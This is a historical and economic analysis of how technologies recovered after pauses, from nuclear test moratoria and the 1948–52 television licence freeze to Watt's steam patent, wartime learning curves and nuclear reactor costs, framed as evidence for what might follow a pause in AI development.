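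The largest of these Soviet tests, on 30 October 1961, had a yield of 50,000 kilotons and is still the most powerful explosion people have ever made. Whether it was a jump depends on which trend it is compared with. The record Soviet yield had risen from 22 kilotons in 1949 to 2,900 in 1957, which is seven doublings in eight years. At that rate, the four more doublings needed to reach 50,000 kilotons would have taken nearly five years. They took four, so the bomb was less than a year ahead of schedule and looks like a full recovery from the pause. On a straight line through the same two points, it was about 130 years ahead and would be one of the large discontinuities in AI Impacts' collection.

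Neither figure is good evidence of how the moratorium affected the technology. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a demonstration, and the designers delivered the bomb about four months after he approved it. Engineers had already adapted an aircraft in the 1950s to carry a bomb of this size. The designers also deliberately halved the yield of the bomb, which could have produced about 100 megatons. It weighed 27 tonnes and was less efficient than an American bomb that entered service during the moratorium, producing about 1.9 kilotons per kilogram compared with the American bomb's design yield of about 5.

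American yields did not jump. The largest US test of 1962 was about 8 megatons, compared with 15 in 1954, because the armed forces wanted lighter warheads and had little use for larger explosions. The number of US tests did recover, reaching nearly 100 in 1962, compared with about ten in 1961 and 77 in 1958.

The two countries stopped and restarted testing at almost the same time, so the differences between their restarts are informative. In *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, the physicist Ogle (1985) reconstructed the American side from documents and more than 70 interviews. According to the book's foreword, the Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in the first 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, with every sign of careful preparation. The foreword gives the largest as 63 megatons, an early American estimate. The United States had meanwhile dismantled most of its testing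 facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. Its first test after the pause was underground, on 15 September 1961, and it did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

The foreword calls the American restart "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". It also warns that the underground tests of the 1980s preserved only a small fraction of the skills needed for atmospheric tests. In a pause of less than three years, the United States lost enough skill to delay its restart by months, while the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, had almost no delay.

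### The television licence freeze of 1948 to 1952

By 1948, American television stations were interfering with one another because the Federal Communications Commission had placed them too close together. On 30 September that year, the commission stopped considering applications for new stations. It expected to need about six months to revise the channel assignments, but took three and a half years, partly because it also had to choose a colour standard and decide how many channels to reserve for education.

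The freeze stopped new station permits, but almost everything else in television could keep improving. Companies that already held permits could finish building, so the number of stations rose from about 50 at the start of 1949 to 98 a year later, before levelling off at 108. Those stations kept making programmes and gaining experience. In 1951 the telephone company AT&T completed a link that carried live television from coast to coast. The share of American households with a television rose from 9% in 1950 to about a third by 1952, and people in cities without a station were eager for one.

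The Commission ended the freeze with a decision in April 1952. It spaced the old VHF channels further apart and opened 70 more channels at higher frequencies, in the UHF band. About 700 applications were waiting. A Denver station went on the air in July, within days of receiving its permit. The first commercial UHF station opened in Portland, Oregon, that September with a transmitter that RCA had used for experiments in Connecticut during the freeze. By the start of 1954 there were about 350 stations.

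That is the clearest rebound among these cases. About 225 stations opened in 1953, nearly five times as many as in 1949, when companies were still using up old permits. If the total number of stations had kept rising at the 1949 pace, it would have reached about 285 by the start of 1954, and the actual total was higher. Openings then fell to fewer than 60 in 1954 and about 30 in 1955, as one would expect once a backlog is gone.

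But the industry passed that line only because of the roughly 120 stations on the new UHF channels. Without them, the total would have been about 230. Most existing sets could not receive UHF without an adapter, and many of the new stations soon closed, leaving only about 75 commercial ones by 1960. The line may also be too low, because television was so new in 1949 that growth might have accelerated without a freeze.

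A count of stations measures deployment, which in this case required no new inventions. Each new owner could buy equipment that manufacturers already sold and copy methods that 108 stations had worked out, so the backlog could clear as fast as owners could build stations. A government that stopped companies from releasing AI models, but let them go on building better ones, might see a similar rush of releases when it lifted the ban.

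### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 to 1975

Biologists first joined DNA from different species in 1972 and 1973, and some of them soon worried that an altered bacterium might spread disease. In a letter in July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments involving genes for toxins or drug resistance, and those involving DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The committee also urged caution with animal DNA in general. Heninger describes the halt as covering all work with recombinant DNA, which is broader than what the letter requested.

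The Academy had no power to enforce the request, but scientists observed it anyway. The pause lasted about seven months. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules but not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment. AI Impacts notes that researchers must follow these guidelines to receive the agency's money, and that the rules are still stricter than before 1974, though the agency has relaxed some of them.

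Techniques that the moratorium did not cover improved quickly. Chemists got better at making DNA from scratch, and in 1977 two groups published fast methods for reading its sequence. Progress after Asilomar was also rapid. In 1978 scientists at Genentech, a young California company, and the City of Hope medical centre made bacteria produce human insulin, which went on sale in 1982.

This should not be called catch-up growth, because the field was less than two years old when the halt began and had no trend to return to. Seven months is also too short for much of an overhang to form.

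The race to make insulin is better evidence about the rules that replaced the halt. The guidelines required strict containment for work with natural human genes, so a Harvard team took its experiment to a military laboratory in England in 1978, where it failed because rat DNA contaminated the samples. The Genentech group won with insulin genes it had built chemically, a method the restrictions had made more attractive because the strictest rules did not apply to synthetic DNA. When rules replace a limit, progress may speed up in whatever direction the rules leave open.

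### The ban on civil supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud double bang. Since April 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration has forbidden civil aircraft to exceed the speed of sound over land without special permission. Military aircraft are exempt. Supersonic flight over the ocean remained legal, so the Anglo-French Concorde could carry passengers between New York and Europe at twice the speed of sound from 1977 until 2003.

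The ban removed the largest potential market for supersonic airliners, but the pause also had economic and technical causes. Congress had stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Two big American airlines gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, shortly before the rule was issued. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and only 14 entered airline service.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban within 180 days and set an interim noise standard. The order allowed 18 months for a proposal on permanent noise rules and two years, until mid-2027, for the final version. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would also permit supersonic flight over land if no boom reaches the ground. Either approach would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. That is a large relaxation, but a Concorde would still be too loud to fly supersonically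 from New York to Los Angeles.

No airliner is ready to use the new freedom to fly faster than sound. Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025 without an audible boom on the ground. Its planned airliner, Overture, would cruise at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde despite half a century of advances in materials, electronics and computer simulation. Boom hopes Overture will cost much less to run.

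Engines help explain why so little held-back progress has accumulated. Airline engines have improved enormously since 1973, largely because engineers fitted ever larger fans, which save fuel below the speed of sound but create too much drag above it. Rolls-Royce stopped working with Boom in 2022, and Boom set out to develop its own engine. An input can improve for decades in ways that are of little use to the banned technology, because other customers are paying for the improvements.

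### How long policies last

If the supersonic ban ends, it will have lasted more than fifty years. Such cases are to be expected if, as Heninger argues, governments seldom end a ban completely. In support, Heninger cited Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums, which covers more than 800 state policies since 1900 on which the vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance largely decides votes that close, so the policies that narrowly passed should otherwise be much like those that narrowly failed.

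A century later, just under 80% of the narrowly approved policies were in force, and so were just under 40% of the narrowly rejected ones, because supporters had got them adopted later. Winning the first vote therefore raised the chance that a policy was in force by about 40 percentage points. Heninger mistook this difference for the share of approved policies that survived. Only about one in five had ended, so the study supports his argument more strongly than he realised.

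The result may not carry over to a pause in AI, because most of the policies were meant to be permanent, whereas a pause might have an expiry date. Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people lose interest in an issue after the vote, and policies that attracted more attention afterwards were less likely to last. The supersonic ban fits this explanation, since for decades hardly anyone had a supersonic aircraft to fly and few politicians had a reason to revisit the ban. AI companies, however, would have a strong reason to keep a pause in the news. Agreements between rival countries are even more fragile, because one government can end them alone, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

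### Whether sudden endings bring more catch-up

The fastest rebounds followed the test moratorium and the television freeze, the only two pauses that ended suddenly and left people mostly free to do what had been stopped. Battleship limits loosened over several years, and the largest ship that followed was still behind the old trend. Biologists replaced their halt with guidelines, and airlines are being offered a noise limit. This pattern fits the idea that a sudden and complete end makes catch-up more likely.

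Two cases are weak evidence for a rule, though, and they had other things in common. Both stops lasted less than four years, compared with fifteen for the battleship holiday and more than fifty for the supersonic ban. In both short stops, trained people stayed at work, and someone was ready to pay as soon as the limit ended. A short pause that keeps its workforce might be followed by a fast restart even if the limit were lifted gradually. These cases can't show how much of the speed came from lifting the limit suddenly and how much came from the short pause and intact workforce.

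Here too, the quick recovery was in the amount of activity. Soviet scientists carried out the tests they had been saving up, and broadcasters opened the stations for which they had already applied. Neither count measures how far the technology had advanced compared with where it would have been without the pause. Weapons designers still had to learn from their tests after 1961, and the results they would have had in 1959 and 1960 arrived two or three years late.

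## Patents and secrecy orders that ended

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed number of years. Meanwhile, materials, tools and related technologies keep improving, and rivals who know the expiry date can prepare new designs. The legal barrier then ends for everyone on the same day, so historians know when to look for a burst of held-back progress.

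A patent blocks progress less than a ban does, because the owner and any licensees can keep building the technology and learning from it. A secrecy order forbids an inventor to publish, so outsiders may not know the invention exists.

### Watt's steam engine patent

Thomas Newcomen's early type of steam engine wasted fuel because it heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. James Watt added a separate condenser, where the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot. He patented it in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, argue that Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, used the patent to hold back the whole technology. Jonathan Hornblower had patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781, and William Murdoch, an employee of Boulton and Watt, had built a high-pressure engine in the early 1780s. Boldrin and Levine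 argue that neither man could develop his design freely, and that other inventors waited for the patent to expire before releasing theirs.

Boldrin and Levine estimate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under Watt's patent and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it expired. The first figure is an average for 1760 to 1800, when total power rose from 5,000 to 35,000 horsepower, but the patent began only in 1769. The second relies on a total of 100,000 horsepower for 1815, which is the midpoint between estimates for 1800 and 1830, so it cannot show whether growth sped up as soon as the patent expired or twenty years later.

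The percentage growth rate hardly changed. The midpoint implies about 165,000 horsepower in 1830, so total power grew by 5.0% a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 5.3% a year from 1800 to 1830. At a steady percentage rate, total power rises by a larger amount each year even if the law stays the same. Growth before 1800 might have been faster without the patent, but these figures show no surge when it ended.

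### Fuel efficiency after 1800

Fuel efficiency is a better test because it measures the quality of the engines rather than demand for them. Engineers measured it as "duty", the pounds of water an engine could lift one foot per bushel of coal. The best records come from Cornwall, where copper and tin mines bought expensive coal shipped from Wales. From 1811, the mine manager Joel Lean, and later his family, published monthly reports on the pumping engines there.

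| Year | Best engine (duty in millions) | Average of reported engines (duty in millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 9.5 (improved Newcomen engine) | – |
| 1776 | 21.6 (Watt) | – |
| 1798 | 27.0 (Boulton and Watt) | – |
| 1813 | 26.4 | 19.5 |
| 1820 | 41.3 | 28.7 |
| 1828 | 76.8 | 37.1 |
| 1834 | 90.9 | 47.8 |

Boldrin and Levine are right that efficiency rose little in the later years of the patent and a great deal afterwards. They put the gain between 1810 and 1835 at fivefold, but in Lean's figures the best engine improved about 3.5-fold from 1813 to 1835, and the average engine about 2.5-fold. The figures come close to fivefold only if one compares the average engine at the start with the best one at the end.

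In 1813, thirteen years after the patent expired, the best engine in the reports was still slightly less efficient than the best Boulton and Watt engine of 1798. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes the years from 1800 to 1811 as a period of "slackness" in Cornwall. Boulton and Watt had charged the mines a third of the money their engines saved on fuel. Once these payments stopped, mine owners were content with the saving and neglected their engines. Boulton and Watt stopped receiving orders from Cornwall and called Murdoch, their engineer there, back to Birmingham.

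Cornwall may therefore have lost some of its skill because the patent ended. A Boulton and Watt engine at the Stray Park mine had a duty of only 16 million in 1811, and its duty doubled within about three years after the engine first appeared in the reports. Some of the early improvement after 1811 was probably a return to previous standards.

Most of the later improvement came from high-pressure steam. Engineers let the steam into the cylinder, shut the valve early in the stroke, and let the expanding steam push the piston the rest of the way. Watt had patented this use of expansion in 1782, but it saved little fuel at the low pressures of his engines, which reached at most about 10 pounds per square inch. Cornish engines worked at 30 to 50. In 1812 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick built one whose layout became the standard, and he did not patent it.

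High-pressure steam created problems that nobody could have solved in advance on paper, and no theory of the time explained why it saved fuel. The sudden force of the steam broke pumps and engine parts, and engineers spent much of the early 1820s strengthening them. In the mid-1820s, Samuel Grose showed how much fuel careful insulation of an engine's cylinder and pipes could save. Nuvolari finds three bursts in which the best engines pulled ahead of the average, in about 1811–18, 1826–34 and 1838–42. Progress then stopped because higher efficiency strained the machinery so much that repairs cost more than the coal saved.

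This looks much more like new learning than the release of stored-up progress. The new designs arrived quickly. Trevithick had patented a high-pressure engine by 1802, and Arthur Woolf had revived the two-cylinder engine by 1804. But engineers needed three or four decades of building and repairing engines to get the full benefit. In terms of the earlier model, much of the improvement depended on engineers' own experience, which the patent had kept them from gaining.

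The duty figures are reliable enough to show that the gain was real. Tests in the 1830s suggested that the reports overstated the water lifted by about 4 to 10%, far too little to explain a gain of 2.5-fold or more. The reports were more likely to include large engines than small ones, so their average may be too high for Cornwall as a whole.

The reports may have caused some of the progress. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, credits the rapid gains to engineers sharing their results, which let them copy whatever worked. Cornish engineers also largely gave up patenting. Their share of British steam engine patents fell from 9.4% up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when they were leading the field. But copper mining was expanding in the same decades, and each new engine was a chance to try something different. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from sharing results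 and how much from building more engines.

### Whether the patent was the main obstacle

Boldrin and Levine suggest that Watt's patent delayed the high-pressure engine by about 16 years, and ask whether it set back the Industrial Revolution by a decade or two. Selgin and Turner replied in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) that an earlier version of this argument relied on a distorted summary of the history. In *Watt, Again?*, they found many of the same faults in the 2008 version.

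Selgin and Turner (2011) argue in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* that high-pressure steam came late for reasons other than Watt's patent, including that many people thought such engines were too dangerous. They think the patent inspired Trevithick to revive a supposedly obsolete technology to avoid Watt's claims, so it may even have brought the high-pressure engine forward. That would resemble the race to make insulin, in which safety rules pushed scientists towards synthetic DNA.

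The two sides also disagree about how much the patent covered. Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010) reports Selgin and Turner's argument that the law of the time did not allow a patent on a general idea. In practice, rivals could not rely on this. During the lawsuits of the 1790s, Watt published a notice claiming six features of his engine, and practically any departure from the Newcomen design used at least one of them. The courts confirmed the patent in 1799, and the owners of other disputed engines, including Hornblower's, then settled.

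In *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, Bottomley uses archives to portray Boulton and Watt as reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license their invention. The economist Frederic Scherer, whom Boldrin and Levine quote, had concluded that the firm's refusal to license other engine makers clearly slowed improvement. Nuvolari also judges the patent very harmful to innovation. All three could be partly right if the firm became more willing to license over time, but rivals would already have lost years of work by then.

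Evidence from Lancashire partly supports Selgin and Turner. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009) report in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* that Lancashire kept using Watt's low-pressure engine even though engineers widely discussed the fuel savings of the Cornish type. High-pressure engines did not become common in its cotton mills until the 1840s, some forty years after Watt's patent expired.

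Cheap coal explains much of this delay. By one estimate, a high-pressure engine in about 1835 would have paid for itself in a mill only where coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton, and Lancashire coal was cheaper. Nuvolari thinks this figure is too high and calculates that by 1841 the threshold had fallen to about one shilling. A mill also needed smooth rotation, which the jerky Cornish cycle could not provide. Fear of explosions may have mattered too, although the records show no boiler explosions in Cornwall from 1831 to 1850, when high-pressure engines were common there.

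Hornblower's engine is the best candidate for a finished advance that Watt's patent held back. Boldrin and Levine call it significantly more efficient than Watt's engine, but Nuvolari judges the two about equally efficient, because a second cylinder brings little benefit at low pressure. Woolf's later version combined two cylinders with high pressure. Most Cornish mine owners waited for his patent to expire in 1818 before installing one. In 1825 a mine tested a new Woolf engine against a new single-cylinder engine of similar size. Both reached a duty of about 42 million, and Cornish mines adopted the single-cylinder engine because it was cheaper to build and maintain.

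People often adopted a device quickly once its patent expired. Another inventor's patent had prevented Watt from using a crank to turn a wheel, so he used a more complicated set of gears until that patent ended in 1794, when he switched to the crank. Few Cornish mines bought William Brunton's patented furnace for treating ore before the patent expired, but it then spread throughout the county. These cases resemble the rush of television stations after the licence freeze, because people were adopting something that already worked.

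### Patents that courts struck down

Watt's patent is a single case, and we can't observe how the engine industry would have developed without it. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman's *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015) compares many patents, using 1,357 decisions between 1983 and 2008 by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. This court hears appeals in patent cases and can declare a patent invalid, after which the patent no longer stops anyone from using the invention.

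Galasso and Schankerman studied the effect of losing a patent by using the court's random assignment of three judges to each case. Some judges are much more willing than others to strike patents down, so chance partly determines which patents survive. If patents assigned to those judges later attract more follow-on work, the loss of protection is the likely cause. A simple comparison of invalid and surviving patents could mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, an owner whose invention is attracting a lot of interest may spend more on defending it, so the patents that survive may be the ones other inventors would have built on most.

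The study measured follow-on work by counting citations from later patents by other inventors. In the five years after a court invalidated a patent, the patent received on average about 50% more of these citations than it would have if the court had upheld it.

Galasso and Schankerman found that removing a patent increased follow-on work only when a large company owned the patent, and that the increase came entirely from small companies. They found this effect in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. They suggest that large owners and small inventors often fail to agree on a licence. Where companies can easily agree, a patent may block very little follow-on work, so removing it would have little effect.

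The increase in citations began about two years after a court decision. That delay makes publicity from the case a less likely cause. It also fits better with inventors starting new projects than with inventors releasing finished work. But patents take time to prepare and process, so some of the increase could still have come from ideas inventors had held back. Inventors also had less chance to prepare than Watt's rivals, because they did not know in advance how the court would rule.

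The 50% rise is relative to patents that remained in force, so it could mean that follow-on work had returned to its normal rate rather than caught up. To show catch-up growth, a researcher would need to find that follow-on work rose above the rate for similar inventions that had never been blocked. Citations also count related inventions without measuring whether products became faster, cheaper or more efficient.

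### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The orders were most common in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government cancelled nearly all of them together at the end of the war, so a large amount of hidden knowledge could become public within a short time.

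Daniel Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that companies given secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected classes of technology, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made it harder to bring inventions to market and reduced follow-on work by other inventors. They did appear to keep sensitive technology out of public view, as the government had intended.

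Gross's findings on the end of these orders are closer to a slow restart than a surge. If releasing held-back knowledge normally led to a surge, this should have been a favourable case, because the inventions already existed and the restriction ended for most of them at about the same time. Companies may have chosen other subjects during the war and stayed with them because their staff had gained experience there. Inventors elsewhere had also spent those years on problems that did not depend on the secret results.

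The result is harder to interpret because military demand fell at the end of the war in many of the fields where secrecy had been most common, so companies might have moved some of their research elsewhere even without secrecy orders. Patents are also an incomplete record of wartime technology, since the armed forces could keep improving a secret invention. Gross found a lasting loss of later patents and commercial use, but this does not show that the technology's performance fell behind its old trend.

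## Statistical studies of interrupted production

Detailed production records survive from the Second World War, as well as patents. Economists have used the production records to estimate two quantities that determine how much catch-up is possible: how much of a product's progress comes from outside its own production and might continue if people stopped making it, and how quickly producers lose skill when output falls.

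### Outside progress and experience in wartime factories

As the tests of Wright's law and Moore's law showed, experience and outside progress are hard to separate when production grows steadily. A fall in cost can also increase experience. If a radio becomes cheaper for a reason unrelated to experience, people buy more radios, so factories make more and gain experience.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production to get around both problems. Battlefield needs determined most orders, and price mattered little. In 1940 officials had twelve criteria for awarding contracts, including price. By March 1942 the War Production Board had cut the list to three, which did not include price.

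Military output also rose quickly, levelled off and fell, rather than changing steadily over time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September, and was making far fewer by the next spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even when output dropped.

Lafond and colleagues assumed that cost depends on both experience and time:

*c = c₀ × Z^(−β) × e^(−αt)*

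Here *c* is the cost of one unit, *c₀* is a constant, *Z* is cumulative production and *t* is time in months. The exponent β measures how strongly cost responds to experience, and α is the monthly rate at which cost falls independently of experience. If production stops, *Z* stays the same and cost falls only at the rate α.

They estimated α and β from three sets of data. The fall per doubling in the table follows from their estimates of β.

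| Data | Coverage | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the fall from the outside trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and Ford products | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Total cost per unit | 523 military products, each at two dates | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | Price indices for seven branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

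These shares are the basis for the finding that experience and the outside trend contributed roughly equally, which the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), repeats. Labour hours fell much faster than costs, probably because most of the labour-hour series come from the fast-improving aircraft industry and because factories installed more machinery, which saves labour but costs money.

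Taken at face value, these shares imply that a five-year pause would leave 1.7 to 3 years of progress available when it ended, if the outside trend continued at its full rate and nobody forgot anything. The remaining 2 to 3.3 years would be a lasting delay.

### How firm the shares are

The "outside trend" in this study includes everything that lowered costs as time passed. For labour hours, the trend is a fall of about 23% a year, which is far too fast for general industrial progress to explain. New machinery in the war plants and government research probably account for some of it, and much of the spending on them would stop if production stopped. The 33% share may therefore overstate how much progress would continue during a pause.

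Lafond and colleagues also checked whether growth in total war production lowered the cost of individual products, as it might if factories learned from one another. They found no consistent effect, so the source of the outside trend remains unclear. The share attributed to experience also includes any effort that grows with output, such as research to improve the production process.

The estimates also depend on the statistical method. The main estimate for labour hours uses changes from one month to the next. Comparing levels instead reduced the outside trend to 0.4% a month, which is about 6% of the total fall and statistically hard to distinguish from zero. Using monthly changes but measuring experience up to the previous month raised the trend to 3.6% a month, or about 55% of the fall. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when each branch of the War Department could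 have its own trend, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate.

Nobody recorded how much experience producers had with each product before the war. Lafond and colleagues estimated that aircraft manufacturers built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, and they applied the same ratio to every model. Other assumptions about earlier experience often raise the outside share, but the researchers judged that it could not plausibly exceed about 70%.

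Products also varied widely around the averages, with some becoming much cheaper with experience and others hardly changing. Mishina's earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when the plant cut production, which suggests that little of the progress there came from outside. This pattern did not hold across the larger collection of data.

Most of the factories mass-produced fixed designs. Boeing, for example, settled the main design of the B-17 after building 134 of the 6,981 that the Seattle plant eventually made. The study therefore measures how quickly production costs fell for things people already understood how to make, and cannot show how much discovering new designs depends on experience.

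### How quickly producers forget

The main wartime estimates assume that experience lasts. Individual workers forget some of what they know, but economists disagree about how much organisations forget, as Morris Kleiner describes in the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*. A company can lose experience even if nobody forgets anything, because skilled people leave and their replacements have to learn from scratch.

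The highest well-known estimate of how fast producers lose experience comes from the Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple modeled each yard's experience as a stock that shrinks by a fixed percentage every month, then grows by that month's output. The best fit implied a loss of about 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep only about 3% of its experience.

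Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, studied the same industry with new data from original documents in the US National Archives. Thompson's estimates of forgetting were much lower and "may well be zero". The data let Thompson account for changes in the mix of ships each yard built. This could matter a great deal, because labour hours may rise when a yard switches to an unfamiliar type of ship, and a researcher who cannot see the switch may mistake the rise for forgetting.

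Lafond and colleagues also tested for forgetting in their own data. For labour hours, the best fit implied that experience was lost at 9% a month, which would leave about a third of it after a year. But this model fitted the data only slightly better than one without forgetting, and it raised the outside share from 33% to 46%.

Forgetting is hard to detect in military production because output is usually smooth. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, points out that the same data might fit a 20% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output with no forgetting, or a 25% fall with some forgetting. Civilian orders vary more. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, and yearly output ranged from 4 to 42.

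At first the L-1011 followed the usual learning curve. Plane 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first plane. Lockheed then cut production during a slump in air travel, and the hours per plane rose. They reached a second peak at plane 181, which the company finished in March 1980, after output had recovered.

Lockheed's workers went on strike for three months in late 1977, when output was already very low, and Benkard found that the strike could not explain the later peak in hours per plane. Keeping idle workers on the payroll could not explain it either, because hours per plane would then have peaked when output was lowest. Forgetting fits the timing better, since Lockheed had to train people as production increased again. Union rules added to the disruption by giving senior workers first claim on better jobs, so filling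 one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them.

Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, or 39% a year. Hours also rose because Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage in 1978, and skills from the older versions only partly carried over. The estimates account for this, but the two changes came so close together that it is harder to be sure how much each contributed.

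The kind of work probably matters too. A review of psychological research in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports that people may forget almost nothing about tasks that need continuous control, such as riding a bicycle, but a good deal about procedures, such as operating a computer. How much they forget depends on how much they had learned and how long ago, not on how quickly they learned it.

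### What forgetting would do to a restart

A rough calculation shows how much these disagreements matter. In the data on total unit costs, costs fell by about 9% a year, and the outside trend lowered them by about 5% a year. Suppose production of an item that costs 100 to make stops for five years while the outside trend continues. The table combines these figures with different rates of forgetting.

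| Five-year period | Cost of the first unit afterwards |
|---|---|
| No pause | 62 |
| Pause, nothing forgotten (Thompson's lowest estimate) | 77 |
| Pause, 4% of experience lost a month (Benkard) | 89 |
| Pause, 25% of experience lost a month (Argote, Beckman and Epple) | 200 |

At the L-1011's rate of forgetting, about half of the gain from outside progress is lost. At the highest rate, the product restarts at twice its old cost. This is hard to believe over five years, because the formula removes experience without limit, while drawings, tools and machines may survive. People also usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so the cost of the first unit after the restart may overstate the lasting damage.

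None of the three forgetting rates comes from a five-year stop in production. The Liberty shipyards and Lockheed were still producing while they lost experience, so they kept some of their workforce. A company that dismissed everyone could lose skills faster than Lockheed did.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Some skills are never written down, so they can disappear even if every document survives. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on interviews with American weapons designers. The designers used computer models but had to judge how far to trust them, a skill they learned over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for long enough, later designers would partly have to reinvent the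 bomb.

Their historical evidence includes countries that tried to build an atomic bomb after the United States. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from spies in 1945, but did not explode its own version until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to the American project, but did not explode a bomb until 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so these delays can't be attributed to missing skill alone.

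Fogbank, the code name for a material used in nuclear warheads, is a closer parallel to interrupted production. The United States made it until 1989, then needed more about a decade later to refurbish warheads. According to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. Problems making Fogbank delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

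At first, engineers could not make Fogbank of the right quality even when they followed the old process. According to an account from the Los Alamos laboratory, they eventually traced the problem to one ingredient. A modern cleaning step was removing an impurity that the material needed, and the original makers had never known that the impurity mattered. The purer ingredient made the product worse until engineers learned how to use it.

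### The cost of nuclear power

In his survey for AI Impacts, Heninger noted that American nuclear reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, before stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Advocates think looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, to 1960s levels. They do not predict that costs would fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now, which would make reactors about a million times cheaper. Heninger took this as a sign that people don't expect overhangs in other technologies.

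The million-fold figure comes from extending a decline of about 18% a year, based on only four years of data, 1963 to 1966. At that rate, if a reactor cost $1,000 per kilowatt in 1966, it would have cost about one cent per kilowatt in 2023, or roughly $10,000 for an entire large plant. No change in regulation could lower the cost that far, because the concrete and steel alone cost far more. Heninger accepted that the trend would probably have ended anyway, but thought that what advocates hoped for would not amount to even a partial overhang.

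The hoped-for tenfold reduction would return costs to their 1960s level. Whether that counts as catch-up depends on how costs would have changed without the stricter rules, which cannot be determined from the data. If costs would have levelled off soon after 1966, the reduction would bring them fully back to trend, but if they would have kept falling for decades, it would recover none of the missed progress.

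Heninger's cost figures come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016). The paper covers 349 reactors in seven countries and gives "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. In 2010 dollars, US costs fell from about $6,800 per kilowatt for the earliest demonstration reactors to less than $1,000 for some reactors begun in the late 1960s. Reactors under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 cost between $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt.

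In a critical reply published in 2017, Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler argued that overnight costs omit much of the real expense of a delayed reactor, which builds up large interest charges. They also argued that early experimental and demonstration reactors are misleading evidence about commercial costs. Lovering and colleagues defended overnight costs as a way to compare construction costs across countries with different interest rates.

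The steep fall in costs that Heninger extended is also doubtful because part of it may reflect a sales strategy. In the mid-1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen reactors at fixed prices to attract customers, and lost heavily on them.

Regulation caused only part of the later rise in nuclear construction costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, found that expenses outside the standard reactor equipment, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. Later plants of a given design also tended to cost more than the first. If much of the rise had other causes, relaxing the rules would recover less than advocates expect.

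One reader of the survey thought that nuclear power does count as an overhang. The reader argued that engineers have developed several generations of better reactors, most of which the industry has not built. But the workers, mines and factories needed to support them do not exist. The reader therefore expected looser rules to bring slow growth while the industry rebuilt, then faster growth that would still fall short of the level it would have had without the restrictions. Solar power with storage might also become cheap enough to take the market first.

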